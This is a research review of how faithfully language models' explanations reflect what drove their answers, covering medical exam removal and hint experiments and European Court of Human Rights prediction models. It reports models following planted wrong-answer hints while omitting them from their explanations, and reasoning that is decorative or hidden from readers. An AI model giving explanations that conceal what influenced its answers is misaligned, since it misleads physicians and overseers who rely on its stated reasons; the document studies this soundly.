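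The verdict on the facial features is doubtful for a different reason. A cleft palate, a small jaw and the heart defect all fit DiGeorge syndrome, so the model may have used all three even if the heart defect alone would have led it to the same answer.

### When either of two findings is enough

Suppose a question mentions a butterfly-shaped rash across the face and an antibody typical of lupus. An invented model responds as follows.

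| Findings in the question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Rash and antibody | Lupus |
| Rash only | Lupus |
| Antibody only | Lupus |
| Neither | Rheumatoid arthritis |

The model cites both findings, and both affect its answer, since it would not have said lupus if both were missing. But removing either one alone doesn't change the answer, so the test counts both as unused and the explanation scores 0 out of 2. Shapley values would give each finding half the credit. The single-removal test is occlusion applied to stated reasons, and it misses the effect of these findings just as occlusion can miss the effect of a repeated word.

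*Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) illustrates the problem with an example from philosophy. Two children throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and either rock alone would have shattered it. The bottle still breaks if one rock is taken away, so removing one cause at a time leads to the conclusion that neither rock broke it. Mueller recommends adding causes as well as removing them. In the lupus example, adding the rash to a question with neither finding would change the answer, showing that the model uses the rash. Removing both findings together would also work, but with five cited facts there are already 31 combinations to remove.

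Exam questions are full of such redundancy because their writers usually supply several clues to the right answer. In Afolabi and colleagues' sample question, a baby boy has repeated bacterial infections, silver hair and unusual white blood cells, which together point to a rare inherited immune disorder. Afolabi and colleagues redacted "recurrent bacterial infections", but the next sentence still says that he has been in hospital several times "due to his bacterial infections". They acknowledge that removing one step at a time gives only a lower bound on that step's influence, and Bolla and colleagues concede that redundant cues may remain.

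Editing a medical question often should not change its answer. In *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning*, Xu, Gao and colleagues (2026) edited questions by, for example, reversing a symptom's severity, changing the patient's age or deleting a sentence. Two clinicians reviewed 197 of the edited questions and found the original answer still defensible in 98.5% of them.

### Answers that change by themselves

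Redundancy makes the cited facts look less important than they are, while random variation makes them look more important. Language models usually choose each word partly by chance, so the same question can get different answers. If a model gives its usual answer in 90% of runs and one particular alternative in the rest, two runs will disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). In a removal test, every such disagreement would count as a causal effect.

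*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) shows how large this effect can be. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 444 questions that R1-14B, a small open model, had answered correctly and asked them again unchanged. The model answered wrongly in 20.5% of the repeats.

Models also react to trivial changes in wording. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) tested DeepSeek-R1 on 919 MedQA questions. The model changed its answer 14.9% of the time when they swapped the patient's gender and 14.1% of the time when they harmlessly reworded a single sentence, so the first figure alone does not show a gender bias. They argue that any such test needs a baseline of harmless edits that alter about as many words as the edit of interest, and that repeating the same question is not enough. When they reanalyzed an earlier study of patients' gender and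 writing style, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated runs, but only 2 of those 14 exceeded the effect of rewording.

Neither removal study has such a baseline, but Bolla and colleagues measured how often rewording a whole question changed the answer. The table shows those figures next to the removal scores. All figures are percentages, and the last two columns split the removal score by whether the model's original answer was right.

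| Model | Changed by rewording | Changed by removing a concept | Removal, right answers | Removal, wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 16 | 25 | 23 | 35 |
| GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 | 28 | 20 | 50 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B) | 14 | 33 | 30 | 52 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 14 | 13 | 9 | 41 |
| MedGemma-27B | 10 | 23 | 21 | 36 |
| OpenBioLLM-8B | 51 | 28 | 25 | 32 |

For three of the six models, removing a cited concept changed the answer no more often than rewording the question did. OpenBioLLM changed its answer far more often after rewording than after removal, so its removal score of 28%, though higher than MedGemma's, does not show that its explanations are more faithful. The comparison probably overstates the problem, because rewording a whole question alters more words than a removal does and is a stricter baseline than Yang and colleagues recommend. DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 19 percentage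 points more often after removal than after rewording, which suggests that at least some of its cited concepts affected its answers.

Bolla and colleagues also report that the removal score was lower on questions that a model answered more consistently (correlation −0.466). They conclude that a model that always gives the same answer may be relying on a stable shortcut. But random variation alone would produce a negative correlation, because an answer that changes between identical runs will also change after a removal. MedGemma's removal score was 90% on the questions it answered least consistently.

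### Why correct answers score lower

*Right Answer, Wrong Reason* claims that explanations of correct answers are less faithful than explanations of wrong ones. Removing a concept cited in the explanation changed 21.2% of correct answers and 39.8% of incorrect ones. Bolla and colleagues suggest that models often reach correct answers by shortcuts and then justify them with plausible clinical language.

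The same pattern can arise by chance. A hypothetical model always answers 80 of 100 questions correctly and guesses on the other 20, with an even chance of being right. The facts it cites have no effect on its answers. On the first run it gets 90 questions right, including 10 of the guesses. When a cited fact is removed, it guesses again on the 20 hard questions, so on average 5 of the 10 right guesses become wrong and 5 of the 10 wrong ones become right. The removal score is therefore 5 out of 90 (about 6%) for correct answers and 5 out of 10 (50%) for incorrect ones, although the explanations are equally unfaithful.

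Redundant clues could also produce this pattern. Several clues usually support the right answer, so losing one makes little difference, whereas a wrong answer may rest on a single misread finding. Bolla and colleagues found the lowest scores on easy questions, where MiniMax, for example, scored 3.5%, compared with 38.2% on hard ones. Shortcuts, redundancy and chance would each produce this result, and the data can't distinguish between them.

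The invented model also helps explain a puzzling result from Afolabi and colleagues. They took the rate at which removing a step made right answers wrong and subtracted the rate at which it made wrong answers right. This "net flip" was negative for all three models (−0.28 for ChatGPT, −0.16 for Gemini and −0.04 for Claude), and they concluded that removing a step improved predictions more often than it harmed them. But the two rates have very different denominators, since ChatGPT had 92 right answers and only 8 wrong ones. Multiplying each rate by the number of questions it is based on gives the average effect of a removal on the set of 100.

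| Model | Right at first | Right answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Questions spoiled | Questions repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 92 | 5% | 31% | 4.6 | 2.5 |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 86 | 11% | 14% | 9.5 | 2.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 89 | 9% | 22% | 8.0 | 2.4 |

Removing the cited facts did more harm than good for every model, but chance alone would also produce a negative net flip. The invented model, whose cited facts have no effect on its answers, has a net flip of about −0.44. Accuracy is a better guide, because random variation should leave it unchanged on average. It fell by 2 points for ChatGPT, 5 for Gemini and 8 for Claude, though only Claude's drop was clearly more than noise. (The main text of the paper gives Claude's drop as 1 point, but its results table gives 8, which fits the other figures.) If anything, this is weak evidence that the cited facts helped the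 models.

The removal experiments show that a model's answer to an exam question seldom depends on any single fact it cites, so a physician shouldn't assume that the answer would have been different without a particular finding. But the experiments don't show that three-quarters or nine-tenths of the stated reasons were made up afterwards, or that correct answers have worse explanations.

Bolla and colleagues also report a "rationalization gap", which needs similar caution. Pairs of models agreed on 81% of answers but shared only 8.8% of the concepts they cited. Yet when a single model answered the same question repeatedly, its lists of concepts overlapped by only 3% to 13%, although the accompanying reasoning was similar in meaning. The comparison most likely treated different wordings of the same concept as different concepts.

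### Editing the reasoning itself

Xu and colleagues tested whether a model's answer depends on the chain of thought it writes. They cut the chain of thought short, deleted or reordered steps, or replaced a decisive word, then had the model continue from the altered text. Across 14 models and four sets of medical questions, the median change in accuracy was about zero. Nine of the models also answered without any chain of thought, and the median difference in accuracy was under half a point. For these models and questions, the written reasoning was evidently not needed to reach the answer.

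They also edited the questions themselves. When they changed "acute mountain sickness" to "chronic mountain sickness" in one question, Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, still reasoned about the acute form and gave the same answer. In 72.9% of such edits, the reasoning did not mention the change and the answer stayed the same. In some of these cases, the model may have considered the new detail and not mentioned it because it judged it irrelevant. That doesn't explain the mountain sickness example, where the reasoning describes a condition that the question no longer contains.

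Xu and colleagues call such reasoning "decorative" rather than unfaithful, because it does not cause the answer but may still correctly describe what did. Most of their models were small and old by 2026 standards, and exam questions that mainly require recall may need little written reasoning. On a harder problem, a model may depend on its intermediate steps.

### Planting a hint

A hint test avoids most of these difficulties. The experimenter adds a sentence that points to a wrong answer, then checks whether the model adopts that answer and whether its explanation mentions the hint. Afolabi and colleagues added sentences such as "Hint: the correct answer is B" and asked for two to four sentences of reasoning before the answer. The table shows the results for wrong hints.

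| Model | Correct without hint | Correct with wrong hint | Chose the hinted option | Mentioned the hint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5 | 91% | 26% | 74% | 0% |
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 89% | 20% | 80% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 87% | 13% | 85% | 0% |

Claude acknowledged the hint in about 41 of the 80 cases where it adopted the wrong answer the hint suggested. The researchers searched for acknowledgments using set phrases containing "hint", so they may have missed some that were worded differently.

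Results for correct hints are harder to interpret. No model acknowledged a correct hint, but most of the answers would have been correct anyway, so there was usually no influence to report. The omission matters only for the 9 to 14 answers per model that changed. *CRoS* (2026), a paper on training models to reason more faithfully, avoids this problem by counting only cases in which a model switches from the correct answer to the hinted wrong one. It reports the share of those cases in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

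The hint test provides stronger evidence than ablation because the experimenter predicts one specific wrong answer. Random variation can make a model abandon a correct answer, but the model will rarely switch to the option that the experimenter named. When Linzmayer and Elhadad repeated their 444 questions unchanged, R1-14B moved to a given wrong option 5.2% of the time, compared with 86.0% with a hint. The hint test also avoids the problem of redundancy, since the rest of the question supports a different answer. The experimenter therefore knows that the hint caused most of the switches and can check whether the explanation mentions it.

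Afolabi and colleagues also tried a subtler influence. They showed each model three solved examples in which the correct answer was always option B, followed by a question with a different correct option. The models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases, and no explanation mentioned the position of the options. Since position had little influence, this omission isn't evidence of unfaithfulness. Gemini may be an exception. It was right 97% of the time when the correct answer was another option but only 80% when it was B, possibly because it avoided B after seeing it three times. If so, position did affect its answers, though in the opposite direction from the one expected, and its explanations didn't mention this.

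### Newer models

Linzmayer and Elhadad ran the most recent medical hint test, which includes GPT-5.4, a model OpenAI released in March 2026. They used 8,627 questions and added either a bare statement of the wrong answer or an invented clinical claim in its favor. GPT-5.4 chose the wrong option 5% of the time with no addition, 21% with the invented claim and 49% with the bare statement. The bare statement raised that rate by 71 points when it was attributed to a clinical guideline, 53 when it had no source and 4 when it was attributed to the patient.

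On a subset of 1,153 questions, 87% of GPT-5.4's responses to the bare statement did not mention it, and 61% of those gave the wrong answer the statement had named. So in about half of all cases, the model followed the hint without mentioning it in its explanation. When given invented evidence instead, the model adopted the wrong answer without repeating the invented claim in only about 1% of cases. Its stated reasons were therefore a fairly good guide to the influence of a false clinical claim, but a poor one when the model had simply been told the answer.

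Two open models in the study showed their full reasoning as well as their final response, and the reasoning often differed from the response. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b left the added sentence out of at most 6% of its reasoning, but left the bare statement out of 93% of its responses, which are what a user would normally read. The providers of the leading commercial models withhold the full reasoning, so physicians and researchers cannot check whether the same happens in those models.

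Reasoning can carry a hint's influence even when it never mentions the hint. Linzmayer and Elhadad took 20 such passages from R1-14B, attached growing portions of each to the same question without the hint, and let the model finish. The probability of the hinted answer typically reached 50% after about 72% of the passage. In these cases, the written reasoning seems to have helped produce the answer, unlike most of the reasoning that Xu and colleagues tested. However, Linzmayer and Elhadad did not compare these passages with ordinary reasoning, in which the model may also settle on an answer only near the end.

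Zhou, Zou and colleagues (2026) tested invented claims on 11 model configurations, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6, in *MedMisBench*, the source of Linzmayer and Elhadad's questions. On average, a single false claim turned 51.5% of correct answers into wrong ones, and in 45.4% the model switched to the option the claim supported. They did not examine whether the models acknowledged the influence. There appears to be no comparable medical test yet of models released in the second half of 2026. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that stated reasons help people and models predict a model's behavior, and notes that frontier models increasingly resist planted hints. GPT-5.4 was somewhat more resistant than ChatGPT-5, though the questions and wording differed.

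The hint test shows that a fluent medical explanation can omit the main cause of an answer, but a physician can't use the test to learn which of the patient's symptoms and test results the model relied on in an ordinary case. Most patients' questions don't contain a sentence that states the answer. Researchers also disagree about whether leaving out a hint makes an explanation unfaithful or merely incomplete, and a model may have no reason to repeat something the user has just told it.

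## Measuring which facts a medical model relied on

To learn which facts in an ordinary exam question a model relied on, experimenters have to test all of them, including those its explanation leaves out. The removal experiments on MedQA deleted only facts that the model had cited, so they could show that a cited fact didn't matter but couldn't detect uncited facts that influenced the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, developed a measure that covers both cases.

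### From a list of facts to a score

The measure needs a second language model, and Matton and colleagues chose GPT-4o. GPT-4o lists the facts in the patient's description, such as age, vital signs or mental status, and assigns each one to a category, such as demographics or clinical tests. It then rewrites the question once for each fact, so that a reader can no longer tell what that fact was, without changing anything else. On other material GPT-4o also swapped one value for another, but on MedQA it only removed facts, because the researchers found it hard to judge what a small change in, say, a measure of heart function would imply.

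The model under test answers the original question and every edited version 50 times, writing its reasons before each answer. The effect of a fact is the distance between the two distributions of answers:

effect = Σ P′(y) × ln[P′(y) / P(y)], summed over the answer options y

Here P(y) is the share of runs in which the model chooses option y for the original question, and P′(y) is the share after the edit. If a model chooses one option in 90% of runs and another in 10%, and an edit changes the shares to 80% and 20%, the effect is 0.04. If the edit changes them to 50% each, the effect is 0.51.

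Fifty answers are too few to measure small effects well, so Matton and colleagues estimate all the effects together in a hierarchical regression, which assumes that facts of the same category tend to have effects of similar size. If clinical tests often have strong effects across the dataset, the regression leaves a large estimate for another test result mostly unchanged. If age rarely matters, the regression shrinks an apparent effect of age, which is probably noise. The direction of an effect can still differ between questions.

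GPT-4o also reads the 50 explanations for the original question and records how often they imply that each fact influenced the answer. Matton and colleagues define faithfulness on a question as the correlation between the facts' effects and these mention rates. A score of 1 means that mention rates rise in step with effects, and a negative score means that the explanations tend to mention less influential facts more often. The score for a dataset is the average over its questions, estimated with a second hierarchical model because a correlation over about ten facts is unreliable.

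### A fact that went unmentioned

On 30 MedQA questions, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50 for faithfulness (90% interval 0.18 to 0.77), GPT-4o 0.34 (0.05 to 0.65) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.30 (0.01 to 0.59). The intervals overlap widely, so the ranking is uncertain. The patient's age and sex had little effect on the two GPT models' answers, and their explanations seldom mentioned either. Clinical tests tended to have larger effects, but the explanations cited only some of them.

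One question describes a 19-year-old woman with anorexia who collapsed at cheerleading practice and asks for the best long-term treatment. The table shows all nine facts GPT-4o listed, with the results for Claude.

| Fact | Effect on Claude's answers | Explanations that cite it |
|---|---|---|
| Alert and oriented on arrival | 0.32 | 0% |
| Refuses fluids and meals | 0.10 | 96% |
| Age | 0.09 | 0% |
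| Vital signs | 0.07 | 100% |
| Believes she is overweight | 0.07 | 100% |
| Collapsed at practice | 0.05 | 84% |
| Fluids given in the ambulance | 0.05 | 0% |
| Anorexia | 0.04 | 100% |
| Sex | 0.03 | 0% |

Claude usually chose cognitive-behavioral therapy for the patient, but without the statement that she was alert and oriented, it most often chose in-patient psychiatric care. Matton and colleagues note that this change may be medically reasonable, since an alert patient may have less need for hospital care. But none of Claude's explanations mentioned her mental status, so a physician reading them would conclude that it had not affected the choice.

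Claude's score on this question is −0.27 and depends heavily on one fact, mental status. The plain correlation, recalculated from the table, is −0.33 with that fact included and about +0.2 without it.

The anorexia has a surprisingly small effect, given that it is the condition to be treated. As in the removal experiments, other clues, here the patient's refusal of meals and her belief that she is overweight, make up for the missing one. *Walk the Talk?* acknowledges this weakness and proposes removing related facts together in future. Until then, Claude's score drops whenever it cites the anorexia, even though the citation may well be accurate.

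A correlation also doesn't reflect how large the effects are. For GPT-4o, no fact in this question had an effect above 0.04, so its score of 0.13 reflects differences between effects that are all close to zero. The measure is most convincing when one fact determines the answer. All three models scored 0.95 on five social-bias test questions whose text gave the answer, such as who stayed in the car after an accident. The overlapping clues in exam questions may lower the scores on MedQA even when explanations are accurate.

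### What the second model can get wrong

Matton and colleagues checked by hand 50 MedQA questions that GPT-4o had edited and found errors in 10%. In some, the fact being edited still appeared elsewhere in the text, so its effect looks too small. In others, GPT-4o also changed a second fact, so the effect measured for one fact can include the effect of another. In the lists of facts for 2 of the 15 questions they inspected, two entries overlapped, such as the patient's symptoms and the reason for the visit, and removing one also removed the other.

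They expect these errors to have little effect on the overall scores, and they checked the edits behind each published example. However, GPT-4o was also one of the three models tested, so it edited the questions, answered them and then judged what its own explanations implied.

Replacing facts instead of removing them can produce impossible patients. When *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* replaced facts in descriptions of breast cancer patients, one edit produced a woman in her thirties who had gone through menopause at 40 or later. A model's response to her case is little evidence of how it treats real patients.

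Parcalabescu and Frank (2023) raised a more basic objection in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*. They argued that tests of stated reasons measure whether a model's outputs are consistent with one another, not whether an explanation matches the model's inner workings. The objection also applies to Matton and colleagues' measure, which compares answers with explanations without examining the network. It may matter less to a physician, because if removing "alert and oriented" changes the recommendation, an explanation that omits the phrase is misleading however the network computed the answer.

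### Changing the prompt or the training

McMillan, Dominici and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Transparent Reasoning*, used the same measure to study whether users and developers can make stated reasons more faithful. They tested GPT-4.1-mini and two sizes of Meta's open model Llama 3 on 20 MedQA questions and 20 questions from the social-bias test. A typical bias question describes two people and asks which is incompetent. Most of the bias questions have no clear right answer, so the paper reports accuracy only for MedQA.

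The researchers varied the number of solved examples in the prompt and tried three other arrangements. In one, the model answered before explaining. In another, it wrote out its reasoning and then gave an answer, which they evaluated separately. In the third, placeholders hid the key facts, and the model had to say which ones it needed and answer from those alone. Each MedQA cell in the table gives faithfulness, then accuracy.

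| Setting | MedQA: GPT-4.1-mini | MedQA: Llama 70B | MedQA: Llama 8B | Bias test: GPT-4.1-mini | Bias test: Llama 70B | Bias test: Llama 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No examples | 0.169 / 92% | 0.217 / 78% | 0.286 / 44% | 0.613 | 0.683 | 0.658 |
| 3 examples | 0.205 / 94% | 0.146 / 74% | 0.143 / 44% | 0.509 | 0.692 | 0.649 |
| 10 examples | 0.206 / 92% | 0.153 / 68% | 0.282 / 50% | 0.489 | 0.610 | 0.682 |
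| Explanation after the answer | 0.063 / 79% | 0.145 / 70% | 0.418 / 41% | 0.419 | 0.530 | 0.607 |
| Reasoning, then a separate answer | 0.131 / 84% | 0.093 / 71% | 0.201 / 50% | 0.254 | 0.400 | 0.621 |
| Hidden facts | 0.175 / 86% | 0.120 / 61% | 0.253 / 45% | 0.561 | 0.570 | 0.597 |

McMillan and colleagues conclude that faithfulness decreases as accuracy increases. On MedQA, this pattern holds across the three models when the prompt has no examples. With three examples the order reverses, and the most accurate model is also the most faithful. Within a single model, the more accurate settings were often more faithful too. Across the six settings, the correlation between faithfulness and accuracy, calculated from the table, is about 0.9 for GPT-4.1-mini, 0.6 for Llama 70B and −0.4 for Llama 8B. So a user of GPT-4.1-mini would not have had to give up accuracy to get more faithful reasons.

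All of these differences are uncertain. The 90% intervals for faithfulness are typically about 0.6 wide, and on MedQA 16 of the 18 intervals include zero. The accuracy figures come from only 20 questions.

The strictly post-hoc arrangement, with the explanation after the answer, lowered accuracy by 13 points for GPT-4.1-mini, 8 for Llama 70B and 3 for Llama 8B, compared with the prompt without examples. Faithfulness fell in five of the six comparisons, all except Llama 8B on MedQA.

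McMillan and colleagues also gave GPT-4.1-mini and Llama 70B solved examples written by the other model. On MedQA, this lowered GPT-4.1-mini's faithfulness from 0.205 to 0.162 and left its accuracy at 94%. Llama 70B's faithfulness rose from 0.146 to 0.237, while its accuracy fell from 74% to 73%. Both models scored lower on the bias test. The researchers suggest that models explain themselves more faithfully with examples in their own style, although one of the four comparisons, Llama 70B on MedQA, contradicts this.

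Instruction training, which uses examples and human feedback to teach a model to follow requests, improved both faithfulness and accuracy on MedQA. Llama 8B's faithfulness rose from 0.019 to 0.286 and its accuracy from 40% to 44%. Llama 70B's faithfulness rose from 0.084 to 0.217 and its accuracy from 53% to either 68% or 78%; the paper gives both figures for what appears to be the same setting. Some of the improvement in faithfulness may come from the measurement, because models without this training write long and sometimes confusing explanations that another model may misread. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* used a different measure on the open Olmo 3 models and also found that explanations improved in the later stages of training.

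### Accuracy and resistance to hints

In *MedOmni-45°*, Ji, Guo and colleagues (2025) report a "universal trade-off" between performance and safety. They asked seven models 1,804 multiple-choice medical questions, once without a hint and up to 14 times with a misleading one. The hints included an appeal to a clinical guideline, a suggestion from the user and a highlighted option.

This benchmark measures performance as accuracy without a hint. Safety combines two scores, one for resisting hints and one for the faithfulness of the written reasoning. Ji and colleagues plotted safety against performance and drew a line at 45°, where the two are equal. No model was above the line, and the open model QwQ-32B came closest, at 43.81°.

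A position below the line shows that a model's safety score is lower than its accuracy. It doesn't show that resisting hints lowers accuracy, as "trade-off" would normally mean. The faithfulness score, as printed, also makes high safety hard to reach, because it is the share of all prompts on which a model both switches to the hinted option and acknowledges the hint. Every acknowledged switch is also a failure to resist, so a model's resistance and faithfulness scores can't add up to more than 1. For example, a model that follows 2 hints in 100 and acknowledges both would score 0.98 for resistance but only 0.02 for faithfulness, while one that follows 60 and acknowledges 30 would score 0.40 and 0.30. If faithfulness were instead the share of followed hints that a model acknowledged, the first model would score 1 and the second 0.5.

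### Predicting what a model will do next

*A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, first released in February 2026, presents the main evidence for the faithfulness of models' stated reasons. Its test assumes that someone who knows why a model gave an answer should be better at predicting its answer for a similar patient.

In one task, a model reads a short description of a patient, says whether the patient has heart disease and gives its reasons. A second model, the predictor, sees the description, the answer and a similar patient. It predicts the first model's answer for the similar patient, once without the reasons and once with them. If A₀ is the predictor's accuracy without the reasons and A₁ its accuracy with them, the score is

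(A₁ − A₀) / (1 − A₀)

For GPT-5.2, accuracy rose from 72.5% to 82.05%, so the reasons removed 9.55 of the 27.5 points of error, or 34.7%. Across 18 models, this share ranged from 11.0% for the smallest Qwen 3 model to 36.5% for Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google. For the commercial models, it was between 26.8% and 34.7%.

The 7,000 pairs of cases come from seven datasets. Three are medical, on heart disease, diabetes and the return of breast cancer, and the others range from income to moral dilemmas. Except for the moral dilemmas, each pair consists of two records from the same dataset that differ in at most two features. Using existing records avoids impossible patients and allows two facts to change together, which Matton and colleagues' measure does not.

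The results show no evidence that faithful explanations reduce accuracy. On the six datasets with known answers, GPT-5.2 averaged 67.2% accuracy and Gemma 3 4B averaged 52.6%, although their explanation scores were similar. The smallest models did poorly on both accuracy and explanations. GPT-5.2 was right on only 56.7% of the heart disease records, so explanations can help predict a model's answers even when many of those answers are wrong.

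Only part of the score comes from a model's knowledge of itself. The researchers replaced each explanation with one from a model in a different family that had given the same answer. These replacements scored almost as well, averaging 28.0% to 33.2% depending on the family, compared with 30.2% to 35.9% for a model's own explanations. The difference, between 1.7 and 4.3 points, is consistent across families, and the researchers regard it as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of how they decide. However, explanations from a different model with access only to the case and the answer provided roughly nine-tenths of the benefit.

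Part of the benefit also comes from correcting the predictors' tendency to predict too many changes in the answer. When the answer stayed the same, the predictor gpt-oss-20b wrongly predicted a change in 35.4% of cases without the reasons and 18.2% with them. An explanation that only made the first answer sound firm could have reduced this error. The two most accurate predictors gained about 5 points from the reasons, while the other three gained 11 or 12.

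### How an omission can pass the test

The score is an average over related cases, so an explanation can score well while omitting a decisive fact. In an invented example, a predictor is right about 70 of 100 similar patients without the model's reasons and 80 with them, for a score of 33%. The model also relies on marital status, which its reasons never mention and which reverses its answer in 5 of the 100 cases. The predictor gets all five wrong with or without the reasons, but the score is still close to the best in the study. If marital status never differed within a pair, the omission would not affect the score. A misleading hint that appeared in every prompt could go undetected in the same way.

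*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* includes a real omission of this kind. Claude Sonnet 4.5 predicted that a white, never-married woman in an executive job earned more than $50,000 in 1994, citing mainly her occupation. When the description changed to a Black, divorced woman with the same job, education and hours, it predicted that she did not. Its reasons for the first prediction had mentioned neither race nor marital status. Because both changed at once and the model answered each version only once, the case can't show which of them mattered, or whether chance played a part. Sonnet 4.5 scored 33.8% overall, which was among the higher scores.

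After reading the explanation, all five predictors were wrong in 7.7% of cases for GPT-5.2 and 6.4% for Claude Opus 4.5. The paper calls such explanations "highly misleading" and warns that an average score may not be enough where safety depends on the worst case.

The high scores may also not carry over to ordinary medical text. The main experiments used brief descriptions built from tables, with two possible answers. When the researchers used written questions from the social-bias test, with edits made by a language model, the score was 9.4% for Qwen3-32B and 2.9% for Gemma 3 27B, compared with about 35% for each in the main experiments. The subject may partly explain the drop, since moral dilemmas had the lowest score of the seven datasets (6.0%) and diabetes the highest (42.8%). The paper describes this as consistent with Matton and colleagues, but all three models that Matton and colleagues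 tested scored higher on the bias test than on MedQA. The two measures may differ on which subjects produce faithful explanations.

For the Qwen 3 models, the researchers also compared the explanation written for the user with the full chain of thought. Predictors did better with the explanation, perhaps because the chain of thought was more than five times as long and the model had not been asked to identify the important features in it. In late 2026, the UK AI Security Institute and OpenAI reported that newer models can do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so readers can check less of it.

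## Violation rulings at the European Court of Human Rights

Because judges publish the reasons for their rulings, researchers can compare a model's explanation of its predicted ruling with what the court wrote, or ask a lawyer whether the highlighted facts would support that ruling. Much of this work concerns the European Court of Human Rights, whose judgments are public and follow a fixed layout.

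People who believe a European state has breached their rights apply to the Court and name the articles of the European Convention on Human Rights they think it violated. For example, Article 3 prohibits torture, Article 6 guarantees a fair trial and Article 8 protects private and family life. The Court rejects around 90% of applications as inadmissible, often for procedural reasons such as a missed deadline, and rules on the alleged violations in the rest. The judgment sets out the facts in numbered paragraphs before turning to the law. In the standard research task, a model reads only the facts and predicts whether the Court found a violation.

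Court staff draft the facts of a case during the proceedings and finalize them only once the decision is known (T.Y.S.S, Xu and colleagues, 2022, *Deconfounding Legal Judgment Prediction for European Court of Human Rights Cases*). The choice of facts and wording may therefore already reflect the outcome, so predicting a ruling from them is not quite forecasting.

### Paragraphs as reasons

*Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (Chalkidis, Fergadiotis and colleagues, 2021) built the rationale into the model instead of adding it afterwards. The model predicts which articles the applicants alleged had been violated, an easier task than predicting the ruling. It scores each paragraph of the facts, keeps those that score above 0.5 and predicts from the kept paragraphs alone. Training penalizes the model for keeping much more or less than 30% of the paragraphs, and separately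 for a selection that works no better than a random one.

Such a rationale would be faithful by construction if the discarded paragraphs had no influence. But Chalkidis and colleagues acknowledge that a kept paragraph can carry information from a discarded one, because the model mixes information between paragraphs before it selects any.

A lawyer with experience of the Court marked the relevant paragraphs in 50 test cases. For each case, the researchers selected the same number of the model's highest-scoring paragraphs and counted how many the lawyer had also marked. The overlap was 53.6% for the best version of the model, compared with 35.1% for random paragraphs. The model often treated mentions of health problems or medical examinations as support for an allegation of torture, even when there was no concrete evidence of torture.

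An ordinary model had a micro F1 of 73.7. The model that selects paragraphs scored 72.8 when it received the full text and 70.5 when it received only the paragraphs it had selected. The second score is the relevant one if those paragraphs are meant to be the basis of the prediction, so the loss was about three points. The unselected paragraphs alone still gave 55.9, far above the 30.8 of a random classifier, which suggests that much of the useful information appears in more than one place.

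### Misleading cues

T.Y.S.S and colleagues examined what such models learn besides the law. One of their datasets, published in 2019, labels about 11,000 cases as violations or non-violations. About 2,600 of the 7,000 training cases were inadmissible, so the Court had never examined whether a violation had occurred. The facts in these cases nearly always open with a standard sentence giving the applicant's name, nationality and legal representative. In other judgments this information comes in an earlier section, which the dataset leaves out. The word "represented" was therefore a strong sign of the non-violation label, and inserting it into the facts of a violation case could reverse the prediction.

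Paragraph numbers also revealed the label, because they run lower in inadmissible cases, where no section comes before the facts. When the researchers deleted the numbers from the test cases, the macro F1 of a model trained with them fell from 81.23 to 51.16. A model trained without the numbers scored 82.67, so the task doesn't require them. This ablation is better evidence of what the model used than highlights are.

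To remove other cues, the researchers trained small decision trees to find the most predictive words, and an expert on the Court sorted these into legally meaningful and spurious ones. The researchers then added networks to predict the spurious words, the length of the facts and the accused state from the main model's internal representation. They trained the main model to predict rulings while making the added networks' predictions fail.

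The table compares the original model with the version with all the cues removed. Agreement is the share of the paragraphs ranked highest by integrated gradients that experts had marked, calculated much as in the 2021 study. Prediction is macro F1 in the first row and micro F1 in the others.

| Task (test cases) | Agreement: random | Agreement: before | Agreement: after | Prediction: before | Prediction: after |
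|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any violation | 28.22 | 29.73 | 34.48 | 81.23 | 81.53 |
| Articles alleged | 36.65 | 39.07 | 44.84 | 78.08 | 77.46 |
| Articles violated | 36.65 | 40.10 | 45.95 | 69.28 | 68.32 |
| Articles violated, allegations known | 36.65 | 41.36 | 44.91 | 77.42 | 78.71 |

After the cues were removed, agreement between the model's highlights and the experts' markings rose by 3.6 to 5.9 points, while prediction scores changed by at most 1.3. On the first task, the highlights had previously been barely better than random paragraphs. The standard errors are around three points because experts marked at most 50 cases per task, but agreement rose in every comparison.

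Agreement with an expert measures plausibility. But when the researchers changed the model and kept the explanation method the same, the highlights moved closer to the expert's. Some of the earlier disagreement therefore probably came from the model's use of irrelevant text, which the highlights correctly showed. The training also spread the scores over longer stretches of text instead of single words, which may account for part of the gain in agreement.

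### Claims that the Court rejects

A model can do well on this court's cases without predicting its decisions, because most claims that reach a judgment succeed. Staliūnaitė, Valvoda and Satoh (2024), in *Comparative Study of Explainability Methods for Legal Outcome Prediction*, separated three outcomes for each article: the applicant did not invoke it, the court found a violation, or the court rejected the claim. LEGAL-BERT, a version of BERT trained on legal texts, had an F1 of 96.04 for articles not invoked and 78.36 for violations, but only 17.01 for rejected claims. Of 842 rejected claims, it classified 87 correctly, 580 as not invoked, and 175 as violations. The model had evidently learned which facts go with which article, but little about why a claim fails.

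The researchers then scored the paragraphs with integrated gradients and with a contrastive method, which is designed to identify the text that separates the predicted outcome from a specified alternative. They compared the scores with the paragraphs the judges had cited in their reasoning. The correlations were between 0.003 and 0.094 in absolute value, and random scores correlated about as strongly.

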